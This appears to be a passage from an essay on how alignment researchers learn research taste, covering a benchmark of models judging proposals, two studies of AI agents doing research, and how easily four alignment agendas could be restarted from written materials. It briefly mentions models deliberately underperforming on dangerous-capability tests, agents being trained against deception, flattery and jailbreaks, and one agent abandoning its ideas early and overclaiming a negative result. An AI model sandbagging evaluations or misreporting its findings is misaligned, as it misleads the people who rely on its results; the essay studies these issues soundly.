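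Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the results. Baig and colleagues recruited them through MATS and Constellation, a research centre, and assigned four to each question. Working alone, each researcher gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical language-model idea, a 3 meant something a MATS fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time mentor. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores.

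Neither pair heard the other's discussion, so each pair's preferences can be checked against the other's. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, the overall figure was no better, at 49%, but preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time, while weak and medium ones matched less than half the time. Discussion seems to have helped researchers mainly to recognize which of their opinions deserved confidence, so Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences held with strong confidence.

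They also required the two scores to differ by at least two points and limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40. This reduced the number of pairs from 166 to 92.

Most of these pairs compare proposals for different questions, and often nobody outside the original discussion had scored both. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues therefore drew one outside researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two scores. The result matched the label 77.4% of the time, over the 85 pairs that didn't end in ties. That figure ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which of the overused proposals' pairs are dropped. A more usual measure, which requires one outsider to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

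### How far experts agree

Even on pairs chosen because somebody was sure of the answer and saw a large difference, then, a second opinion goes the other way nearly a quarter of the time. A simple model shows what this means for a test. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two researchers each find it with probability *p*, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

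*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77

which gives a *p* of about 0.87. Somebody with perfect taste would score only 87% on this benchmark, because the other 13% of the labels would be wrong. For the 53% agreement before discussion and filtering, *p* is about 0.62.

This limits what a program can teach. Suppose a fellow has a mentor rate her ideas, as in Olah's exercise, and learns to predict his ratings perfectly. If mentors agree no more often than these researchers did at first, her predictions would match a second mentor's judgment on 53% of pairs. An exam marked by one expert would have the same weakness and could fail people whose taste is as good as the examiner's.

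Mentors probably agree more than that about beginners' ideas. The proposals in the benchmark had passed several rounds of filtering, so they were closer in quality than a newcomer's first list would be, and hopeless projects are easy to recognise. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and sometimes judged work outside their area. The 77% may be slightly too high, though, because Baig and colleagues used the same data to check that their filters raised agreement.

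They also had a model sort 129 disagreements from the discussion transcripts by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
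| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More careful reading, clearer writing or a literature search could settle just under a third of these disagreements, and experiments could settle many of those about facts. Differences in weighting are harder to resolve. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a simple check for whether jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training) leave traces in the model, because it was the natural first step. Her partner thought it unoriginal. They understood each other but kept their rankings. A program could teach fellows to argue either case, but it couldn't mark either one wrong.

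### Is taste missing from the text?

The models' scores are noisy too. Fable 5 scored 60% on only 92 pairs, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. The true interval is wider because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals.

Fable 5 also has the highest score of the 19 models. If all 19 had guessed at random on every pair, the highest score would have been about 60% on average, and the scores would have had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The published scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. The headline results therefore look very much like guessing.

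Fable 5 may still do a little better than that. It scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort setting and 60% at its highest, and it improved by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. Even if it has slight taste, it scores well below 77%.

The obvious reading is that research taste is tacit. Models write excellent code, and people have written an enormous amount about coding. But models are poor at judging research, a skill Young thought people learn mainly by watching how a mentor reacts. *TastyBench*, an earlier project, also supports this reading. It found that leading models were quite bad at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, though its researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste.

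The comparison with coding is less telling than it looks, however, because AI companies train their models on vast numbers of programming tasks that a computer can mark, as well as on existing code. Somebody who had read every programming manual but never run a program would also write bad code. So the models may lack practice with feedback rather than text, and Nanda thinks slow feedback makes taste hard for people too. Or the models may be too weak to extract what the text contains.

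Noisy labels could explain part of the shortfall, but not all of it. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model with sound taste that differs from that person's would lose a lot of points. But under the simple model above, a score of 60% means finding the right answer about 64% of the time, still far below the researchers' 87%. Fable 5 scored 64% on the 63 pairs where most outside opinion agreed with the label, and 56% on the 16 where most disagreed. If bad labels were the main cause of the shortfall, its score on the 63 pairs should have been much higher.

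Poor prompting is a better-supported explanation. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when Baig and colleagues asked it to predict a particular researcher's choice, and 62% when they asked for its own choice. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% when it was shown the question and 47% when it wasn't. In their explanations, the models kept giving proposals credit for answering the question, despite instructions not to, which may be why showing it lowered scores. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but five leading models gained an average of 17 points when the question was hidden.

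In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models hadn't. The project's reply conceded that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked things over. Another commenter complained that the models couldn't search the web and used few words of reasoning, so neither side had given a considered opinion.

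For training programs, the effect of giving models the instructions written for the human raters matters more than the models' ranking. Fable 5 scored 46% without the instructions and 60% with them. The instructions are a few pages in which people with some taste explain what they look for. If the gain is real, part of what seemed tacit just hadn't been written down, like the advice to keep the laser's lead short. But other models gained much less. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, went from 46% to 48%, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, went from 58% to 59%.

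When examples of the researchers' scores and comments were added, Kimi K3 rose to 66% but Opus 5 fell to 41%. Judging by their explanations, models often used the examples to form crude rules about individuals, such as that one researcher was a "conservative scorer" who marked down projects built on synthetic data. Fellows who practise predicting a mentor's ratings could also form crude rules about that mentor.

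### Results that would decide it

Running the benchmark on stronger models will test whether today's are too weak. If a later model reaches 77% on fresh pairs without any training on researchers' preferences, the written record was enough to learn research taste from. If models keep improving at other tasks but stay near 60% on this one, the tacit-knowledge explanation becomes much more likely. There is no clear upward trend yet. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, higher than both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

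To test for noisy labels, several researchers would have to judge every pair. If noisy labels are the explanation, models should do as well as people on the pairs where the researchers all agree. Prompting is the easiest explanation to check, by giving models web search, more time and a partner to argue with. All of these tests need a bigger benchmark. With a thousand independent pairs, the interval around 60% would shrink from ±10 points to ±3.

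A test on people would show more directly whether a newcomer can learn research judgment from papers. Capable programmers with no mentor could spend three months reading the literature and the raters' instructions, while similar people spent the same time in a fellowship. Both groups would then judge the same new proposals. If the readers did as well as the fellows, text would be enough for people, even if models couldn't learn from it. If the readers did no better than the models and the fellows came close to 77%, that would be strong evidence that mentors teach something the papers lack.

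Even then, the test would cover only the judging of other people's plans, like the scenario that MATS gives some applicants.

Baig and colleagues also tested models as authors. In December 2025, they slipped two model-written proposals into the real meeting that chooses projects for Anthropic's fellows. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The team had picked the two from 40, so the 37th-place result partly reflects human taste.

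### Good engineers, rejected papers

Two other studies from 2026 had AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through long tasks, carry out whole projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other about detecting when a table of data has drifted from the data a model learned from. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model access and separate credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

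The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including reading the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the study's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' opening ideas were also good. Both reviewers said the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data, saw them fail, and moved on to duller ones. The agent on the personality question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in 14 hours and gave up on all of them with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

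The human researchers had supplied the question. The agents went wrong in deciding how much evidence is enough to drop an idea and when to start again, which Nanda counts as part of taste. Criticism from AI reviewers didn't help much. They found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but listed the fatal ones among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A written list of questions like Shimi's would have the same limitation.

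Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them to report a failure when they had nothing better. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate on its own. Still, they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures.

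### Ten failures fixed

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got a much better result with the same model, Opus 4.8, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, and had agents try to train them out of small models. Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For up to 48 hours, five agents proposed training methods, ran each for about half an hour, saw the score, and read one another's results before trying again.

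The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their best method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to larger models. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

They also asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each researcher had up to eight hours to think but couldn't see a score and revise the idea, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the chosen method look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error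 of about 3 points, the top one would look roughly 8 points better than it was.

More surprisingly, ideas from experienced researchers didn't help either. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. All the runs began with a review of published research, so the comparison suggests that a researcher's first hunch adds little once an agent has the literature and a score to work with, not that human ideas are useless.

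### What a score replaces

The score may reconcile the two studies. Someone who can try 150 methods and measure each one doesn't need to know in advance which is good. The 28 researchers had only one attempt, so they had to rely on judgment, while the agents could rely on search. Kirgis's agents had time and money for many attempts, but they had no score to measure whether each was closer to an answer than the last, so they had to judge for themselves and did it badly.

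On this account, the second study still relied on human judgment, but people had exercised it beforehand. They had decided that flattery was worth reducing and built tests to measure it. Chen and colleagues found that agents working towards a single benchmark made improvements that didn't generalise, so somebody had to know that several different benchmarks were needed. The tests codified this conceptual judgment, so agents could use it without having any of their own.

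It can only be as good as the tests, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that such evaluations are proxies for real-world misbehaviour and that nobody checked whether the gains last through further training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research is hard to supervise, so results could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. A score wouldn't help with that kind of work unless somebody could first say what to measure.

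The studies differ in other ways that could matter. Kirgis and colleagues wanted a paper good enough for a leading conference, while Chen and colleagues wanted an improvement on a small untrained model. The literature also already contained usable remedies. For flattery, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published approach. In a single trial without the literature review, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement, down from 29%.

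Swapping the conditions would show how much having a score matters. Kirgis's question about drifting data would suit this, because a detector can be scored on how often it raises the alarm correctly. If the same agents solved the question once they had that score, it would mean they had lacked a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Chen's agents could work on a fault that has no benchmark and design their own measure. Experts would then grade it blind against human-designed measures.

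## Which agendas could be restarted from written materials

Chen and colleagues' agents made progress because people had already turned each problem into a set of tests. Some alignment agendas would leave a newcomer tests like these. Others would leave her mostly arguments about what to test. Four questions help to estimate how far she could get with each one:

- Do exercises exist whose answers she can check?
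- Do the code and tools still run?
- Can she tell success from failure without asking an expert?
- How often does progress depend on choosing a new problem or redefining the old one?

Good exercises, working tools and clear signs of success would let a new researcher reproduce an agenda's existing results. Extending the agenda is harder if the next step is usually to come up with a new problem or a new definition. None of Refine's five participants had done this by the end of the program, even with a mentor's help.

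### Circuits

Researchers in circuit-level mechanistic interpretability explain a neural network's behavior by finding the parts that produce it and tracing how information passes between them. They then test the explanation by changing or removing those parts.

A newcomer to interpretability would have plenty of exercises. In ARENA's interpretability week, participants replicate results from key papers, including work on induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern. If a text has already mentioned "Mr Okafor", an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Mr".

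A researcher can look for induction heads in GPT-2, which picks each word or word fragment from a list of 50,257. She shows it 50 random items from the list, then the same 50 again, and measures its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct item. Random items can't be predicted, so the average loss on the first 50 should be at least ln 50,257, or about 10.8. If GPT-2 has induction heads, the loss should fall sharply on the second 50. She then switches off the heads she suspects. If the loss on the second 50 rises back towards 10.8, the drop depended on those heads.

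If the loss stays low, she may have picked the wrong heads, or other heads may be able to do the same job. She can find out by switching off more heads. An expert would save her time, but she doesn't strictly need one. It's harder to tell when an explanation is complete. The heads she picked might account for nearly everything GPT-2 does with repeated gibberish but much less of what it does with ordinary prose, and she has no answer key to check how much they should account for.

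The tools evidently worked in June 2026, when ARENA's eighth cohort used them. GPT-2's weights are public, so someone restarting the work could study the same network as the original researchers for as long as somebody keeps a copy.

She could also extend the agenda for a while by looking for known kinds of circuit in networks that nobody has examined. Deciding whether circuits are still worth looking for would be much harder. Nanda, one of the best-known researchers in this work, has become more pessimistic about reverse-engineering networks completely and has partly given it up. ARENA planned a chapter on "pragmatic interpretability" for its eighth course, and one participant in that course asked whether it should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability, given the changing priorities in industry. A 2023 copy of the exercises would still give her excellent training in mechanistic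 interpretability. She could learn about Nanda's change of view from his published explanation, if the materials included it.

### Dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system could do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network. Developers and governments use the results to decide which safeguards a system needs.

ARENA's exercises and the Inspect library would get a newcomer started on model evaluations, and the newcomer could rerun an old test on any model whose weights are public. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the old result.

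An old test also becomes less informative about new models. Levine describes a common measure of AI ability, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a system completes about half the time. On a set of software tasks, this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. Suppose the last evaluators leave behind tasks of up to eight hours when the best model's length is one hour. At seven months per doubling, the best models reach eight hours after 21 months. If the newcomer arrives after two years, they will complete even the longest tasks more than half the time, and she will learn only that their length is above eight hours.

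She would then need to write harder tasks and find skilled people to attempt them, so that she knows how long the tasks take. Those people wouldn't have to know anything about alignment. Security engineers would still be around even if every evaluation researcher had left, so this agenda is easier to restart than it looks.

Interpreting the results is harder. Breaking into a test network shows that a model can do it, but a failure may be due to poor tools, bad instructions or deliberate underperformance rather than a lack of ability. This matters because people often want these tests to conclude that a model is safe, and that conclusion rests on the failures. An experienced evaluator knows what else to try before deciding that a model lacks the ability. She could put much of this on a checklist, but each new generation of models would probably require additions.

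The newcomer would also have to decide which dangers are worth testing for. This takes conceptual judgment, which she would need again whenever models gained a new kind of ability.

### Debate

Supporters of debate hope that when two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, even if the judge doesn't fully understand the subject.

Iliad's notes and solved exercises cover the mathematical side of debate. Participants in ARENA's eighth course asked it to add material on debate and, more often, on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. A basic debate experiment uses two language models, a judge and a script that passes messages between them. It needs little special software, which should help the practical side stay usable over time.

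The newcomer could tell whether a small experiment had worked. Suppose she asks the judges 400 questions about a long document they can't see. They answer 200 unaided and get 60% right, then answer the other 200 after a debate and get 75% right. The standard error of the difference is √(0.24/200 + 0.1875/200), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the 15-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

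But she could score the judges only because she had the document, and researchers want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody can look up. Whether her result applies to those questions depends on how well a judge who hasn't seen a document stands in for one who couldn't understand it, and she can't tell that from her results.

Researchers have already had to rethink the rules of debate once, because an honest debater can't find the faulty step in an obfuscated argument. If most progress in debate comes from noticing such problems and redesigning the rules, a newcomer could run debates long before she could improve the rules.

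### Learning infra-Bayesianism from forum posts

Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, a search for mathematical guarantees about how learning agents behave. She and a collaborator who posts as Diffractor developed infra-Bayesianism, the agenda's theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to describe fully.

An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its probability over complete descriptions of the world, and the usual guarantees require one of those descriptions to be true. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the world. For example, it might predict every second digit of a sequence and allow any values for the others. The agent considers every probability distribution that fits the hypothesis and chooses the action with the best worst case.

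Updating such beliefs on evidence is harder than it sounds. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it's yellow, Priya wins a prize. If it isn't, she learns only that it isn't yellow, and wins if she guesses its colour.

Before the draw, Priya compares two plans. If she plans to guess black, she wins on black or yellow, which is 60 balls out of 90 whatever the mixture. If she plans to guess red, she wins on red or yellow, which could be as few as 30 out of 90, so she plans to guess black.

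Now she hears that the ball isn't yellow, and she updates each possible mixture separately. If there are *n* black balls, the chance of red is 30 / (30 + *n*) and the chance of black is *n* / (30 + *n*), where *n* can be anything from 0 to 60. The lowest possible chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so she switches to red. She has abandoned a plan that guaranteed her a 2/3 chance of winning for one that guaranteed only 1/3, even though she had already planned for this news.

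A student can check all of this by hand. She can also learn the repair without the founders, because the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent of infra-Bayesianism's update rule in 1993. Under this rule, Priya still counts the prize she would have won with a yellow ball, so she sticks to black.

People found infra-Bayesianism very hard to learn from its written record. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* appeared in August 2020, and technical posts and proofs followed the next day. *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of posts on the subject, lists reading times for the five proof sections that total 153 minutes. The proofs probably take longer than that, because the estimate assumes people read functional analysis as fast as forum posts.

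By March 2022, the alignment researcher Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, was advertising for someone to explain the theory better. Several people had told him they "bounced off" the posts, and he was tempted to conclude that nearly everyone did. Demski thought the theory very promising. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still couldn't apply the ideas confidently in his own research.

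The discussion under the advertisement also shows what a good reader can get wrong. One commenter explained the theory clearly to a confused reader and said that its guarantees had required a good update rule. One of the theory's developers replied that this might not be true, and that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. Someone restarting the agenda from the posts alone could have spent a year on update rules before finding that out.

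### Exercises and a course

Between 2021 and 2025, at least seven people besides the founders published introductions to infra-Bayesianism or expositions of it, including Adam Shimi, who later ran Refine. The founders no longer recommend their own introduction because its notation is obsolete, and Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) has replaced it. But some results appear only in the original posts, so a thorough newcomer would also have to learn the old notation.

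*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (2022) also provides exercises on the theory's basic objects and one of its central theorems. It describes this material as a bit distant from much of the later work and says more sheets will follow. In a comment, one reader who worked through the exercises proposed a better definition for one problem, gave a shorter proof for another and asked a new question. Working from the written material, this reader extended the exercises slightly, which is still far from extending the agenda.

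In spring 2025 ALTER, a research organisation in Israel, and the Monastic Academy, a Buddhist training centre in the United States, ran a six-week online course on the background mathematics. Each week had an hour's lecture, an hour's discussion and a problem set meant to take two hours. The teacher, Gergely Szucs, has a Stanford doctorate in mathematics and had worked with Kosoy for two years. Applicants had to submit solutions to two questions, one fairly easy and one hard, so the organisers could choose people of similar ability. The course cost $200, but anyone who attended every week and finished got a full refund.

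The course covered classical learning theory, such as how many examples an agent needs before it can be confident in what it has learned. The organisers had written a longer problem set leading towards infra-Bayesianism, but decided that teaching everything needed to solve it would take much longer than six weeks. They have put the lecture recordings, notes and homework online, and in their last announcement they said they had no plans to run the course again. A newcomer could take the whole course from these materials and, after 24 hours of work, would be ready to start on infra-Bayesianism.

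Kosoy suggests that people who feel ready for research after the lectures apply to her track of the PIBBSS fellowship, where they would have a mentor.

### Who became productive?

The index lists several people who went beyond introductions. David Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, compared infra-Bayesianism's results with those of ordinary learning theory. He states that none of the post's theorems are original, so it evaluates the theory rather than extending it. But he also published a mostly critical review of the theory on the same day, and criticising a framework takes more conceptual judgment than repeating its proofs. He wrote the comparison during a MATS scholarship, so he wasn't learning from text alone.

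Szucs applied the theory to quantum mechanics in 2024, when he was already working with Kosoy. Marcus Ogren proposed a modified version of part of it in 2025, but he is Kosoy's spouse, so he presumably didn't have to rely on the posts.

A writer who goes by Lorxus is a more promising case. In 2023, Lorxus published *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a 12,000-word reworking of the theory, and two months later submitted an entry for a prize named after ALTER. By the end of 2025, an organiser planning a theory program named Lorxus among the more experienced researchers to ask for help. If Lorxus learned the theory mainly from the posts, this would be good evidence that a determined reader can become useful that way, but somebody would have to ask Lorxus how much the founders helped.

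*Lessons from an ambitious alignment program* (2025) describes a five-week program for which 298 people signed up and about 15 took part. The organiser blames the drop mainly on a late and disorganised start. One cause of the delay was the difficulty of writing research guides for each track. Even a high-level guide turned out to require a lot of reading and new mathematics, including for the more technical members of the team. Next time, the organiser plans to start with a reading list and links to existing material, including the infra-Bayesian exercise sheet.

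### How the materials age

ARENA warns that techniques in AI safety can become obsolete "within a matter of months", and its own curriculum has changed about as fast. Soon after its seventh course ended in February 2026, it completed what it calls its biggest expansion ever. McDougall wrote a new chapter on alignment science with five sets of exercises, each meant to take a day or two. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly much more broadly. ARENA also hoped to hire someone full-time in 2026 to keep the material up to date. If everyone left, nobody would make these updates and the curriculum would start to go out of date.

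Some interpretability methods become obsolete because researchers find better ones. If everyone abandoned the field tomorrow, this would stop, and the newest method in the exercises would still be the newest when somebody returned. But code would still break as the software libraries it depends on changed, and methods that worked on old models might not work on the new ones that AI companies kept building.

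ARENA has accidentally set up a way to measure the damage to code. In 2026 it moved its exercises to a new site. It has left the old pages online so that links don't break, but it no longer updates them. Anyone could try the old exercises on a fresh computer once a year and count how many still run. The result would be a rough estimate of how long an abandoned coding curriculum lasts, at least for readers who can't repair it. (Readers with a good coding assistant might hardly notice.)

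Written mathematics stays usable for longer. Infra-Bayesianism's notation became obsolete in less than five years, but the proofs written in it are still valid. Levine's survey contains a better example, the 2014 theorem that two FairBots cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have now written this part of game theory in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and their system automatically writes the proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. A newcomer wouldn't need an expert to confirm that such a proof was correct, though she would still need to decide whether the theorem was about anything that matters.

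The mathematical agendas also build on subjects that universities will go on teaching whatever happens to alignment research. Demski listed topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis as the main background for infra-Bayesianism. Some institutions now also teach how mathematics connects to AI safety. The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course*, in Toronto, covers mathematics for AI safety in 2026–27, including learning theory, game theory and logic, and has room for 60 people in person or online.

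### Learning without the teacher

Most of the evidence about exercises comes from courses with live teachers, so it is weak evidence of what people can learn from text alone. One ARENA participant reported that an assistant would run to answer a question, and a newcomer with only the website would have no such help.

Infra-Bayesianism gives more direct evidence on whether an agenda can be restarted from written materials, because many of its early readers had little besides the posts. A lot of them gave up. But the posts were original research, not written for teaching, so this doesn't show that readers would also give up on better text.

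Some of what teachers do is easy to replace. Before the ALTER course, someone asked whether "for any" in a definition meant "for some pair of states" or "for every pair". A teacher can answer that immediately. Someone studying alone might spend an evening trying both readings to see which makes the problem sensible, or could ask a language model, as participants in the Finnish bootcamp often did.

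The conversations would be harder to replace. One ARENA participant valued "generally orienting myself to what people seem to think is important", especially for learning independently afterwards. Language models may not help much here. Judging by their scores on the TASTE benchmark, they are currently a better substitute for a teaching assistant than for a mentor.

An agenda can restart from written materials even if the average reader fails to learn from them. If 40 capable people tried and 36 gave up, the other four could be enough. Courses mostly report averages, so their results are a pessimistic guide to whether anyone could learn alone. Those four would still have to find each other, and no one could tell them if they had all misread the same definition.

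### A conjectural ranking

The table puts the agendas in order of how easily a capable newcomer could extend them if their researchers left today.

| Agenda | Repeating old results | Extending the agenda | What would age first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-level interpretability | Weeks of guided practice, with clear checks | Feasible at first, by applying known methods to new networks | Software, and the choice of networks |
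| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Easy for public models, impossible for withdrawn ones | Feasible with experts from other professions, but needs new threat models | The tasks, as models outgrow them |
| Debate | Manageable for proofs and small experiments | Hard, because progress often means redesigning the game | The models and judges in the experiments |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Slow, and only for strong mathematicians | Hard, and the known examples mostly involve contact with Kosoy | Notation |

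This ranking is a conjecture based on how people learned parts of these agendas while the experts were still around. None of the infra-Bayesian cases is a true revival, because Kosoy never left. A single documented case of outsiders restarting an abandoned agenda from its papers would be stronger evidence than all four rows.

The order could also change over time. After one year, the interpretability exercises would probably still run, so the newcomer could start at once. After twenty years, she might have to rebuild the software before she could repeat any of them, while Priya's urn would still take her ten minutes.
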